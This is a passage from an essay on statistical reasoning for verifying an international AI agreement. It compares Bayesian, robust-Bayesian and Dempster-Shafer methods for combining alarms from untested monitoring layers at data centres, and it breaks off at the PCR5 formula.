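The likelihood ratio is 0.125/0.0192, or 6.5, and the probability of a violation is 6.2%, so the analyst recommends an inspection. An analyst who guessed 50% for every layer got the same result.

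Now suppose the layers' designer claims that each layer detects 90% of violations, and the analyst accepts the claim without question. This is the earlier case of three excellent layers, in which the probability of a violation was 0.47%. That is less than half the base rate, because the alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 45 but the two silent layers together divide them by 96.

An overconfident designer can therefore help to clear a violator by exaggerating the quality of the silent layers. A prior on d limits this effect. If the analyst gives each layer's claim an independent 50% chance of being right, and otherwise uses the uniform prior, the mean detection rate is 70% and the probability of a violation is 3.2%. This is still below the threshold, but it is about seven times the figure she would get by trusting the designer completely.

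### What a report reveals about the instrument

Once reliability is an unknown in the model, each report is evidence about the instrument as well as about the site. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, examine this for scientific experiments. A hypothesis has a testable consequence, and an instrument reports whether the consequence holds. The instrument is fully reliable with probability r, in which case its report is always true. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the facts are. If the hypothesis has a prior probability of h, and the consequence holds with probability p when the hypothesis is true and q when it is false, then

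P(hypothesis | positive report) = h[pr + a(1 − r)] / {[hp + (1 − h)q]r + a(1 − r)}

With h, r and a at 1/2, p at 3/4 and q at 1/4, one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 1/2 to 5/8.

In a second example, Bovens and Hartmann set h = 0.5, p = 0.9, q = 0.1, and both r and a at 0.2, so the instrument is probably a randomizer, but one that seldom gives positive reports. One positive report raises the probability that it is reliable from 20% to 38%. A second positive report from the same instrument on the same question raises this to 76%, because a randomizer would rarely give two. The probability of the hypothesis reaches 80%. If the second report comes instead from a different instrument of the same quality, each instrument's probability of being reliable rises only to 46%, and the probability of the hypothesis reaches 77%.

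So the repeated test counts for slightly more than the independent one, contrary to the usual advice to seek varied evidence. Bovens and Hartmann prove that, for two positive reports on one consequence, two instruments are better than one only when (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1/2. Agreement between sources can also raise trust in both. In an example from *A defense of Columbo* (2010), the probability that a witness told the truth about the colour of a ball rises from 85% to 95% when a second witness agrees.

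Applying the result about repeated tests to monitoring would be risky. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that Bovens and Hartmann treat unreliable sources as randomizers and compare only full independence with full dependence. He finds that varied evidence regains its advantage if unreliable sources are instead systematically biased. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) adds that an unreliable instrument gives entirely irrelevant information in both models, and proposes a different account of reliability. An unreliable monitoring layer is likely to be biased. For example, a power meter that misclassifies some permitted job as AI training may raise an alarm every time the operator runs that job, so the second alarm would add almost no evidence.

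The model also needs a small change to fit an untested layer. It assumes that a fully reliable instrument never gives a false positive, so the 4 alarms in 200 compliant reviews would prove that each layer was a randomizer. We can instead assume that a working layer catches every violation and raises false alarms in 2% of compliant reviews, while a blind layer raises alarms in 2% of all reviews, whether or not there is a violation. The record on compliant sites then can't be used to distinguish a working layer from a blind one.

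If each layer has an even chance of working, the mean detection rate is 51%, and one alarm and two silences give a 6.0% probability of violation. The probability that the first layer works rises from 50% to 53%, and for each silent layer it falls to 47%. These changes are small because the site is probably compliant, and reports from a compliant site give no information about which layers work. If an inspection then found a violation, the probability that the first layer works would rise to 98%, and the two silent layers would be shown to be blind.

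### One doubt shared by all three layers

Independent priors imply that the layers' weaknesses are unrelated, but a small hidden project can evade several layers at once. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain why for facilities that a state has not declared: small ones are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces. They also report that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They are more confident about declared sites, where inspectors could monitor each chip. Even there, an operator who prepares carefully could disguise the same secret training run from several layers.

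The simplest way to represent this is to assume that all three layers have the same unknown d. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) does something similar for witnesses, with one unknown error rate for all testimony, over which it averages. The analyst has to average the probability of the whole pattern of reports, since she can no longer average each layer separately. With a uniform prior this gives:

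P(reports | V) = ∫ d(1 − d)² dd = 1/2 − 2/3 + 1/4 = 1/12 = 0.083

The likelihood ratio is 0.083/0.0192 = 4.3 and the probability of a violation is 4.2%, so the analyst now recommends against an inspection. The reports, the base rate and the mean detection rate are the same as before, but the layers now share a detection rate d, so they tend to agree. During a violation, a high d makes two silences improbable and a low d makes the alarm improbable. A mixed result is therefore less likely during a violation than it was when each layer's detection rate varied independently.

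The spread of the prior now matters as well as its mean. All the priors in this table have a mean of 50%:

| Prior on the detection rate | Probability of violation, separate rates | Probability of violation, one shared rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): probably very good or very bad | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| Beta(1, 1): uniform | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Beta(2, 2): probably middling | 6.2% | just under 5.0% |
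| Beta(5, 5): fairly sure to be near 50% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Certain to be 50% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

No prior on a shared rate can raise the probability above 7.2%, which is the result when d is certain to be one-third. The generalized Bayesian theorem gives 34.5%.

A shared prior also makes it less reassuring when no layer raises an alarm, because all three may miss a violation for the same reason, such as a good disguise. Three silent layers reduce the probability of a violation from 1% to 0.13% under separate uniform priors, but only to 0.27% under a shared one.

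Real layers probably lie between these extremes. An analyst can give some probability to the shared model and the rest to the separate one, and average their likelihood ratios. With uniform priors, she would recommend an inspection unless she considered the shared model more than about 60% probable. Alternatively, she can model the cause of the shared weakness. El-Mahassni (2013), in *Data fusion and sensor selection from imperfect sources*, extends Maskell's method by making sensors' error rates depend on their surroundings. In his example, a sensor errs 5% of the time in sunshine, 15% under cloud and 25% in rain, all equally likely. Two sensors in the same unknown weather will both err 2.9% of the time, compared with 2.3% if the weather at each were independent. For a treaty, the violator's method of concealment would replace the weather.

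### Long records

Treating d as a single quantity that stays the same across reviews also corrects the worst failure of the generalized theorem, under which 2 alarms in 100 reviews of a site were near-proof of a lasting violation. With a uniform prior on d, the probability of that record is ∫ d²(1 − d)⁹⁸ dd, or about 0.000002, during a violation and 0.000055 at a compliant site. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.036, and the probability of a violation falls to 0.04%.

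That may be too reassuring. The uniform prior makes it very improbable that the layer detects almost nothing, so a long run of silences seems to show that the site is compliant. An analyst who takes that possibility seriously can give it its own share of the prior. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the layer is blind to this kind of violation and would raise alarms 2% of the time whether or not one is occurring. If the layer is blind, the record is equally probable under violation and compliance, so the overall likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.1. After the 100 reviews the probability of a violation is 0.13%, and no record from this layer, however long, could reduce it below 0.1%.

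### Whether a uniform prior expresses ignorance

Supporters of belief functions object that the uniform prior turns ignorance into a claim. The analyst says she knows nothing about d, then calculates as if the layer catches half of all violations, a rate nobody has observed. If an accused state asked where the figure came from, she could only reply that she had spread her probability evenly over the possible values of d.

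The result also depends on which quantity the analyst spreads her probability over. Maskell notes that nobody can be ignorant about every way of describing a quantity at once. If all positions on a map are equally probable, for example, distances from its centre are not. Detection rates have the same problem. Suppose a layer reviews a site monthly and the violation lasts all year. A uniform prior on the monthly detection rate implies a 92% chance of at least one alarm by the end of the year. An analyst could equally well claim ignorance about the yearly rate and give that a uniform prior, which would make the mean monthly rate only 7.7%. With separate rates for the three layers, one alarm and two silences would then give a probability of violation of 3.3% instead of 6.2%, so two analysts who both claim to know nothing about the rates would disagree about whether to inspect.

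I think the Bayesian has to concede this point about uniform priors. The better defence is to stop presenting the prior as ignorance and base it on the judgment of engineers and intelligence analysts, who have relevant knowledge of the layers even if none of them has watched one face a real violator. They could estimate, for example, how many of ten different cheating attempts a layer would catch.

 

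Suppose the engineers, having studied the experiments of 2026, put each layer's detection rate at 90% against a violator who hides nothing and at 45% against one with a new disguise. The intelligence analysts consider the two kinds of violator equally likely. The probability of the reports under violation is then

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1²) + 0.5 × (0.45 × 0.55²) = 0.073

which gives a 3.7% probability of violation and no inspection. An inspection becomes worthwhile if the chance of a disguise exceeds about 72%. These inputs are still judgments, but they concern something that both sides can argue about with evidence, namely how this state would go about cheating.

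The other part of the defence is *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst repeats the calculation with different priors to see whether the decision changes. In one example, Maskell varies the prior chance that an expert has made an error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The leading answer changes only when that chance falls to about 3 in 10,000, so anyone who trusts the experts less than that can accept the result without settling on an exact figure.

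In the three-layer case with separate rates, the test is simple. The probability of a violation exceeds 5% whenever

(mean of d₁) × (1 − mean of d₂) × (1 − mean of d₃) > 0.10

If the three means are equal, this holds for any value between about 13% and 59%. The analyst therefore has to defend the claims that the layers are neither very poor nor fairly good and that their weaknesses are largely separate, but she doesn't have to defend 50% in particular.

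Sensitivity analysis can't justify a decision that depends on the prior. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) objects that a small error in a higher-order probability can change a decision just as a small error in an ordinary one can. It also asks why someone who is unsure of a probability should be certain how probable each of its possible values is. A prior on d replaces a guess at the detection rate with a guess at a distribution over detection rates, which is easier to examine but no better supported by tests.

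With a single site and a single review, the Bayesian can still make a decision, and Maskell points out that one option can be to decline to choose between the answers. But the accused state need not share the accuser's prior. If every prior that either side would seriously defend puts the probability above 5%, they can disagree about d and still agree on an inspection. Here, separate uniform priors give 6.2%, a shared uniform prior gives 4.2%, and the engineers' estimates give 3.7%. Reporting only the first figure would hide that disagreement, so some statisticians keep a set of priors and report the range of results.

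## The case for reporting a range

Robust Bayesian statisticians keep a *set of priors* instead of choosing one. They include every prior the evidence allows, update each by Bayes' rule, and report the lowest and highest results.

The statistician Peter Walley, who developed an influential version of this idea, explained the two limits as prices for a ticket that pays $1 if the site is in violation. The lower limit is the most the analyst would pay for the ticket, and the upper limit is the least she would accept for it. At any price in between, she would neither buy nor sell. For an analyst with a single probability, the two prices are the same, however little she knows.

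### The range for one alarm and two silences

Let L be the probability of the three reports if there is a violation. In the three-layer case,

L = d₁ × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃)

P(V | reports) = 0.01 × L / (0.01 × L + 0.99 × 0.0192)

The probability of a violation rises with L, so the smallest and largest values of L give its range. If each detection rate can be anything from 0 to 1, so can L. L is 0 if the first layer never catches a violation, or if either silent layer catches every violation. L is 1 if the first layer catches every violation and the silent layers catch none. The probability therefore lies between 0 and 0.01/0.0290, or 34.5%.

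Suppose engineers could put each detection rate between 30% and 90%. The smallest L is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003 and the largest is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441. The range narrows to 0.16% to 18.8%, which still includes the threshold.

The wider range covers every prior on the detection rates, including priors that link the layers, because averaging keeps L between 0 and 1. An analyst who is sure that all three layers share one detection rate can report a narrower range, from 0 to 7.2%.

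These figures treat the false-alarm rate and the base rate as known. If each layer's false-alarm rate can vary over the interval that its record allows, about 0.5% to 5%, the upper limit rises from 34.5% to 69%. If instead the false-alarm rate stays at 2% and the base rate can vary from 0.5% to 2%, the upper limit would be 52%. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. If they always coincided, a compliant site could never produce one alarm and two silences, and the upper limit would be 100%. The analyst can at least check this assumption against the layers' records on compliant sites.

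A robust Bayesian still has to defend at least some limits on the base rate, which is how often states cheat. If it could be anything from 0 to 100%, the updated range would also be 0 to 100%, whatever the layers reported. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove that this holds for any evidence. Dempster's rule can move away from complete ignorance, as it did when the generalized Bayesian theorem produced a belief of 0.98 in violation before the base rate was included.

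### Dempster's rule and the upper limit

The generalized Bayesian theorem, combined with the base rate, also gave the upper limit of 34.5%. It uses the most incriminating detection rate for every report, and those rates make L as large as possible.

Gong and Meng give a formula that shows why this happens. Under Dempster's rule, the upper probability of an answer is

highest probability of (answer and evidence) / highest probability of the evidence

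For a violation this is 0.01/0.0290 = 34.5%. For compliance it is 0.0190/0.0290 = 65.5%, so the lower probability of a violation is also 34.5%. Dempster's rule therefore gives a single probability, equal to the top of the robust Bayesian's range.

Gong and Meng compare the rules on a puzzle about three prisoners who await execution. The authorities have picked one at random for parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name another prisoner who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If C was picked, the guard had to name B. If A was picked, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows the probability δ that he would choose B. Given the guard's answer, A's chance of living is δ/(1 + δ), which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

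The unknown δ has the same role as an unknown detection rate, so the rules apply to both cases in the same way. The table includes the *geometric rule*, which replaces the highest probabilities in Dempster's formula with the lowest and gives the lower probability of an answer.

| Rule | Prisoner A lives | Site is in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule on every prior in the set | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 34.5% |
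| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 34.5% |
| Geometric rule | 0 | 0 |

Dempster's rule assumes that the guard was certain to name whichever prisoner he named, so A's chance of living rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whether the guard names B or C. If A bet on these figures, he would be certain to lose money. Before the guard speaks, A would pay 67 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he dies. Afterwards, he would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he lives. He would have spent $1.17 on two tickets that together pay $1. Statisticians call this *sure loss*. Walley and others consider updating every prior in the set the only coherent method because it can never cause sure loss.

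A single untested layer creates the same problem. With a base rate of 1%, the generalized Bayesian theorem gives a 33.6% probability of violation after an alarm and 1.02% after silence. Both are above 1%, so the probability rises whatever the layer reports. The accused state could fairly object to a method that makes it look more guilty just because a monitor was installed.

A set of priors also avoids the theorem's error with long records, because each prior can use the same detection rate for every review. After 2 alarms in 100 reviews of one site, the probability of a violation then lies between 0 and the original 1%.

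### Treating each source as a set

Gong and Meng prove that when an analyst starts with one set of probabilities and learns that some event occurred, the interval from Dempster's rule always lies inside the one from updating every prior in the set. Kyburg also reached this result in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* (1987). The interval from Dempster's rule can extend outside the other when two sources each supply a belief function and the analyst reads each as a set of probabilities.

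In *Robust Bayesianism* (2006), Stefan Arnborg proposes a rule for combining two sources that each supply a set of probability distributions. The rule takes one distribution from each set, multiplies the two and rescales the result, then repeats this for every pair. Arnborg reports that the rule is consistent with Fixsen and Mahler's modified version of Dempster's rule, but not with the original. Karlsson, Johansson and Andler (2009) point out in *On the Behavior of the Robust Bayesian Combination Operator* that Arnborg's rule and Dempster's original rule can give results that do not overlap.

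Suppose, for example, that the possible answers are "secret training run", "other breach" and "compliance", and one source gives each a probability of 1/3. A second source puts half its weight on compliance and half on "one of the two violations, unknown which". Dempster's rule counts that undivided half in full for each kind of violation, so all three answers end up with 1/3. Under Arnborg's rule, the second source represents every distribution that gives compliance exactly 1/2. Combining any of these distributions with the first source's equal probabilities leaves it unchanged, so compliance stays at 1/2. Shafer's warning against reading belief and plausibility as limits on a probability therefore matters in practice.

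Karlsson and colleagues also tested how wide the combined range becomes. They measured imprecision as the average gap between the highest and lowest probability of each answer, from 0 (a single distribution) to 1 (no information). Two sources that mostly agreed produced an imprecision of about 0.34. Two precise sources that strongly favoured different answers produced nearly 1, and so did one precise source combined with a very vague one. The last result is a concern for anyone who plans to add untested layers to a monitoring system, because an untested layer is a vague source.

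### When a report widens the range

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a boxer fights a wrestler, and we know nothing about their relative strength. A witness to both events says that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. The coin must then have landed heads if the boxer was sure to win, and tails if he was sure to lose. So the probability of heads, which was 1/2 before the witness spoke, could now be anywhere from 0 to 1. The range would be the same if the witness had reported the opposite pairing of coin and fight. Gong and Meng take this example from the statistician Andrew Gelman.

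This is *dilation*, in which the range widens whatever the analyst learns. Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman studied it in depth in 1993. A single untested layer also produces dilation. The probability of a violation starts at exactly 1%. After an alarm it is between 0 and 33.6%, and after silence it is between 0 and 1.02%. Both ranges contain the original 1%, so whichever report arrives, the analyst cannot tell whether it makes a violation more or less likely.

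Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that dilation can occur only if the set of distributions includes one in which the report and the answer are independent. For a monitoring layer, they are independent when the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, here 2%. An analyst who can show that the layer's detection rate is higher than this therefore avoids dilation. With a detection rate between 30% and 90%, an alarm gives a probability of 13% to 31% and silence gives 0.1% to 0.7%, so an alarm raises the whole range and silence lowers it.

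Because of dilation, adding a poor source can turn a precise estimate into a wide range. Suppose the layer that raised the alarm has a known detection rate of 90%, so the probability of a violation is 31%. If an untested second layer raises no alarm, the probability becomes a range from 0 to 32%. The lower bound is 0 because the second layer might never miss a violation. An operator could exploit this by volunteering extra monitors of unknown quality.

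Karlsson and colleagues recommend discounting when the analyst knows something about a source's reliability. They mix each distribution in the source's set with the uniform distribution, which by itself would not change the combined result. If the analyst gives the untested layer a weight of 0.5, its silence can divide the odds of a violation by at most three, and the range is 13% to 31% instead of 0 to 32%. The analyst has to justify the weight, as when discounting a belief function, although Karlsson and colleagues allow an interval of weights.

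Gong and Meng think the seriousness of dilation depends on how the range is interpreted. A wider range only rules out some bets for someone who reads its limits as betting prices, but a range that is certain to widen defeats the purpose for someone who wants to estimate a quantity. A government is closer to the second position because it can't decline to bet. If it doesn't inspect, it accepts the risk of a violation.

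Switching to Dempster's rule does not always prevent dilation. In another of Gong and Meng's examples, a pollster asks voters for their party and their preferred candidate, and some leave one or both questions blank. The poll puts one candidate's support between 30% and 70%. Learning a voter's party, whichever it is, widens this range to between 17% and 83% if the analyst updates every prior, and to between 29% and 71% under Dempster's rule. The geometric rule narrows it to between 33% and 67%. Gong and Meng prove that if either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates a probability after a two-way report such as this, the other must narrow it from the same data.

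### The false confidence theorem

A different argument against single probabilities comes from satellite navigation. When two satellites approach each other, navigators use tracking data to estimate how far apart they will pass, then calculate the probability of a collision. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, show that this probability can fall when the tracking data get worse. With poor data, the distribution of possible distances is so wide that little of it falls on distances short enough for a collision.

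In the simplest case, with the same uncertainty in every direction, the highest collision probability that a navigator can calculate is

1 − e^(−1/(2r²))

where r is the uncertainty in the distance divided by the combined radius of the two satellites. At r = 10, this is 0.5%. The navigator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say that ratios above 10 are normal.

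Some navigators respond by treating even small probabilities as dangerous, but no single threshold gives a consistent rate of missed collisions. A NASA group flags any approach with a collision probability above about 1 in 2,300. This threshold catches 91% of impending head-on collisions at r = 10, 65% at r = 20, and none above about r = 34. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, the group therefore could not get a high-risk warning until the uncertainty fell below 170 metres.

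The *false confidence theorem* generalises this to any method that uses data to produce an ordinary probability density for a fixed, continuous quantity. For any level of belief and any probability below 100%, some false proposition will receive at least that much belief with at least that probability. The proof uses an interval around the true value, small enough that almost all the belief falls outside it. The proposition that the value lies outside this interval is false, yet it receives almost all the belief.

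Balch and colleagues conclude that the frequentists are right and the Bayesians wrong about probabilities for events that aren't random. Bayesians have some good replies. The false propositions in the proof are often ones nobody would care about, and Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected propositions matter. They also acknowledge that one could argue the updated probability describes a real frequency if the prior does. If 1% of reviews really are of violating sites, an analyst who reports 99% confidence in compliance will be right in 99% of such cases. A Bayesian can add that a navigator with poor data should get better data before relying on a low probability.

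The reply about frequencies is weak for an AI agreement, because there is no history of violations from which to measure a base rate. The same danger exists in a choice between violation and compliance, although the theorem does not apply directly to it. If the layers are blind to a certain disguise and a state uses it, all three layers will usually report nothing, and the analyst will be about 99% confident that the state complied.

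Reporting a range doesn't remove this danger when the base rate is fixed. When three layers stay silent, the probability of compliance is between 98.9% and 100% for every possible detection rate, including zero. That confidence comes from the base rate and would be the same without the layers.

Balch and colleagues recommend methods that meet Martin and Liu's validity criterion, which requires that a false proposition receive a belief of 1 − α or more with a probability of at most α. An untested layer can't meet this standard for assurances of compliance, because it may be blind and stay silent during almost every violation. Its silence should therefore add no belief in compliance.

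The generalized Bayesian theorem satisfies that restriction before the base rate is included, but its belief in a violation is slightly too high. After one alarm and two silences, the belief was 0.98. The criterion allows a belief that high in at most 2% of reviews of compliant sites. With three layers, any alarm produces a belief of at least 0.98, and at least one alarm occurs in 5.9% of those reviews. A belief of 0.94 after any alarm would meet the criterion.

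### When the threshold falls inside the range

With one alarm and two silences, the 5% threshold lies inside the range whether each detection rate can take any value or only values between 30% and 90%. The government therefore needs a further rule to decide whether to inspect. If the burden of an inspection is 1, the threshold implies that the loss from an undiscovered violation is 20. Without an inspection, the expected loss is 20 times the probability of a violation.

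Under a worst-case rule, the government chooses the action whose highest expected cost is lowest. At a probability of 34.5%, the expected cost is 6.9 for not inspecting and 1 for inspecting, so the government inspects. Under a *regret* rule, it chooses the action that could turn out worse than the best alternative by the smallest amount. Not inspecting could be worse by 5.9 and inspecting by 1, so the government again inspects. The two rules lead to different decisions if all three layers share one detection rate and the range is 0 to 7.2%. The government still inspects under the worst-case rule, because 20 × 7.2% is more than 1. Under the regret rule it does not, because the regret from not inspecting is now at most 0.4, while the regret from inspecting could still be 1.

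Cuzzolin notes that decisions based on ranges of expected utility can be more cautious than traditional ones, and can explain why many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds. This describes how people choose, but it doesn't show that an accused state should accept the same caution. The state would prefer a best-case rule, under which the layers' silence would clear it. An agreement should therefore specify the rule in advance, when no party knows which side the rule will favour.

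For these layers, the worst-case rule means inspecting after any alarm, whichever of the two sets of detection rates the analyst uses. A government could have adopted that policy without calculating any probabilities. The policy is still easy to defend because its rate of unnecessary inspections, one in seventeen reviews of compliant sites, depends only on measured false-alarm rates.

The alternative is to gather more evidence before deciding. Baker and colleagues treat ambiguous findings as something the agreement should be designed to handle, and the methods they describe could provide several steps short of an intrusive inspection. The other parties could start with satellite images and public information, then ask to interview staff, and then rerun a sample of the declared work. Baker and colleagues also discuss refusals to cooperate. The parties could presume that a refusal indicates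 a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. They suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

Consulting another untested layer would be a poor next step. Suppose each of the original layers catches between 30% and 90% of violations, and a fourth has the same limits and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The range is 0.02% to 14% if the fourth layer is silent and 2.3% to 91% if it raises an alarm, so neither result settles the matter.

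A follow-up check with a known detection rate could settle the decision. If the check catches 78% of violations, has a 2% false-alarm rate and errs independently of the monitoring layers, silence lowers the upper limit on the probability of a violation to just under 5%, and an alarm raises the lower limit to 5.8%. In either case, both sides could derive the decision from the same figures. If the layers' detection rates could be anything from 0 to 1, the check would have to catch about 90% of violations for its silence to clear the site, and an alarm would leave the lower limit at zero.

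### Whether a wide range decides anything

Critics of this approach can say that a probability "between 0 and 34.5%" tells a government nothing it can use. The complaint is fair for that set of reports, but other reports lead to different results:

| Reports | Any detection rate | Detection rates of 30% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0 to 1.1% | 0.001% to 0.4% |
| One alarm | 0 to 34.5% | 0.16% to 18.8% |
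| Two alarms | 0 to 96.3% | 18.8% to 93.6% |
| Three alarms | 0 to 99.9% | 97.2% to 99.9% |

For detection rates between 30% and 90%, the decision depends on the assumed rate only when there is a single alarm. At compliant sites, this happens in 5.8% of reviews, and 94% produce no alarms. When there are no alarms, every rate in the range leads to the same decision, so the parties don't need to agree on the quality of the layers. They still need to agree on the base rate, because it was already below the threshold before any layer reported.

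The first column supports the critics more. Even three alarms leave the lower limit at zero, because the set includes layers that never raise an alarm when there is a violation. Nobody seriously believes that about all three layers, so an analyst who keeps the possibility in her set overstates her ignorance. A robust Bayesian should include only priors that someone would defend. This brings judgment back into the calculation, but the judgment can be modest. After three alarms, an analyst who claims only that each layer catches at least 3.5% of violations can put the whole range above 5%.

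## What Zadeh's example and other conflicts between sources show

The reports in the three-layer example conflict, but not badly, since a poor layer could easily stay silent during a violation. Critics of belief functions have focused on sources that contradict each other almost completely. Their standard example comes from Zadeh, who first presented it in a 1979 memo and later wrote *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986).

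Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions. The first doctor gives meningitis a weight of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights:

| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: meningitis (0.99)** | contradictory, 0.9801 | contradictory, 0.0099 |
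| **First doctor: tumour (0.01)** | contradictory, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

The conflict K is 0.9999. The rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Dezert and Smarandache point out in *DSmT* that this result doesn't depend on how unlikely the doctors think the tumour is. It is the same whether each gives the tumour one chance in two or one in a million.

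The same problem could arise in monitoring a data centre. Suppose a network tap and a power sensor both raise alarms, and an analyst considers three explanations: a secret training run, chips removed from the site, or a sensor fault with no violation. From the tap's data, the analyst assigns 0.99 to a training run and 0.01 to a fault. From the power sensor's data, the analyst assigns 0.99 to missing chips and 0.01 to a fault. Combining these with Dempster's rule assigns 1 to a fault, so the analyst would conclude that there was no violation, even though each layer alone indicated one with 99% confidence.

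Part of the problem is that the analyst lists a fault in the tap and a fault in the power sensor as one explanation. They are different events, and combining them makes the layers appear to agree. She could instead treat each layer like Shafer's friend Betty and put the 0.01 on unknown, because a faulty sensor gives no evidence either way. Dempster's rule then gives each kind of violation 0.4975 and leaves 0.005 on unknown, so the belief that there is some violation is 0.995. Where she puts 1% of each layer's weight therefore determines whether the site looks innocent or guilty.

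### What the zeros mean

Bayes' rule gives the same answer as Dempster's if we read the doctors' numbers as likelihoods. Suppose a hospital sees a million patients with each condition. The first doctor makes the report in Zadeh's example for 99% of the meningitis patients, 1% of the tumour patients and none of the concussion patients. The second doctor makes the other report for 99% of the concussion patients, 1% of the tumour patients and none of the meningitis patients. If the doctors err independently, 100 patients will receive both reports, and all 100 will have tumours. The priors here are equal, but any priors that don't rule out a tumour would lead to the same certainty. The example is therefore no reason to prefer Bayes' rule to Dempster's.

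The result depends on the zeros. The first doctor gives concussion no weight, and so claims never to mistake a concussion for meningitis. Suppose each doctor makes that kind of mistake once in a thousand cases, so the zeros become 0.001 and the 0.99s become 0.989. Now 989 meningitis patients and 989 concussion patients also receive both reports, and the probability of a tumour falls from 100% to 4.8%. The probability is 34% if the zeros become 0.0001, and 83% if they become 0.00001.

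Few doctors could say whether they make a particular mistake once in a thousand cases or once in a hundred thousand, yet the diagnosis depends on which it is. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, accept that small non-zero values partly relieve the problem, but doubt that resolving the contradiction arbitrarily is desirable. A zero is even harder to defend for an untested layer, because nobody can know that a power sensor never misclassifies a secret training run as missing chips if the sensor has never been exposed to one.

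Discounting also removes the zeros, and its result is less sensitive to the exact number chosen. At a discount rate of 10%, each doctor's report becomes 0.891 on the favoured diagnosis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 on unknown. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis 0.47, concussion 0.47 and a tumour 0.01, with 0.05 left on unknown. Changing the rate has little effect on the belief in a tumour, which is 0.015 at a discount of 1% and 0.009 at a discount of 20%.

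Zadeh's result also requires a third answer to which both sources assign little mass. If the frame contains only violation and compliance, one layer might put 0.99 on violation and 0.01 on compliance while another does the reverse. K is then 0.98, but the two remaining products are equal, so the reports cancel and the probability stays at the base rate of 1%. That is reasonable, but the probability would be the same if both layers were switched off, and only K shows that at least one of them has gone badly wrong.

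### Haenni's reply and the rejoinder

In 2005 the computer scientist Rolf Haenni argued that Zadeh's model of the problem was at fault, not Dempster's rule. His first remedy was to drop the assumption that the patient has only one condition. The reports of meningitis and concussion then no longer contradict each other, and the belief that the patient has both is 0.98. Dropping the same assumption suits the data centre, because a state could remove some chips and also train secretly on the rest. Haenni's second remedy was to discount both doctors' reports by 20%.

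Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, also defends the original result. If both doctors are reliable and independent, the first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so a tumour is the only diagnosis left. He would not accept the result if the doctors were only partly reliable, or if their opinions had been carelessly translated into weights. In his example of careless translation, the doctor who suspects concussion should have assigned 0.10 to "unknown", and the other should have assigned 0.14 to "unknown" and 0.05 to "meningitis or tumour". With these weights, Dempster's rule gives concussion 0.55, meningitis 0.35 and a tumour about 0.01.

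Dezert and Smarandache, who were promoting a rival theory, were not persuaded. They answered the first remedy with an example in which only one possibility can be true. Instead of three diseases, the sources could disagree about whether a number is a multiple of three, one more than a multiple of three, or two more. They also asked where the 20% came from, and why not 15% or 22%. Finally, they argued that sources can conflict without being unreliable. One professor may call a student very good and another call the same student very bad, and both can be right if one is judging mathematics and the other English.

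The number example shows that allowing several answers at once is not a general solution. The question about the 20% has less force, since any rate between 1% and 20% makes a tumour very unlikely. The professors are a poor example because they are answering different questions. If both had graded the same mathematics paper, they could not both have been right. Martin (2017) says in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that analysts must not combine sources that describe different things.

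Conflict is still strong evidence of unreliability, though not proof. Suppose each doctor has an independent 10% chance of being unreliable, in which case the doctor's report carries no information. Before they report, the probability that both are reliable is 81%. If both are reliable, the total weight on diagnoses consistent with both reports is only 0.0001, so the probability that both are reliable falls to 0.81 × 0.0001 / 0.19, or about 0.04%. An analyst who starts out certain that both doctors are reliable can't revise that belief, so she has to conclude that an extraordinary coincidence occurred and that the patient has a tumour.

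### Other rules for the same numbers

Many researchers blamed Dempster's rule and designed replacements. Most of these multiply the weights as Dempster's rule does, but differ in how they handle the products of weights on contradictory claims.

- Smets's rule leaves them on the empty set, as in the transferable belief model. He reads this weight as support for an answer missing from the frame.
- Yager's rule moves them to unknown, on the view that conflicting sources have told us nothing reliable.
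- Dubois and Prade's rule assumes that one of two conflicting sources is right. The product of "training run" and "missing chips" therefore goes to "training run or missing chips".
- Murphy's rule, as Smarandache and Dezert, in *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence*, describe it, skips the multiplication and averages the two mass functions.
- Proportional conflict redistribution, or PCR5, comes from Smarandache and Dezert themselves. It returns each contradictory product to the two answers that produced it, in proportion to their weights.

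For two sources, the PCR5 formula is

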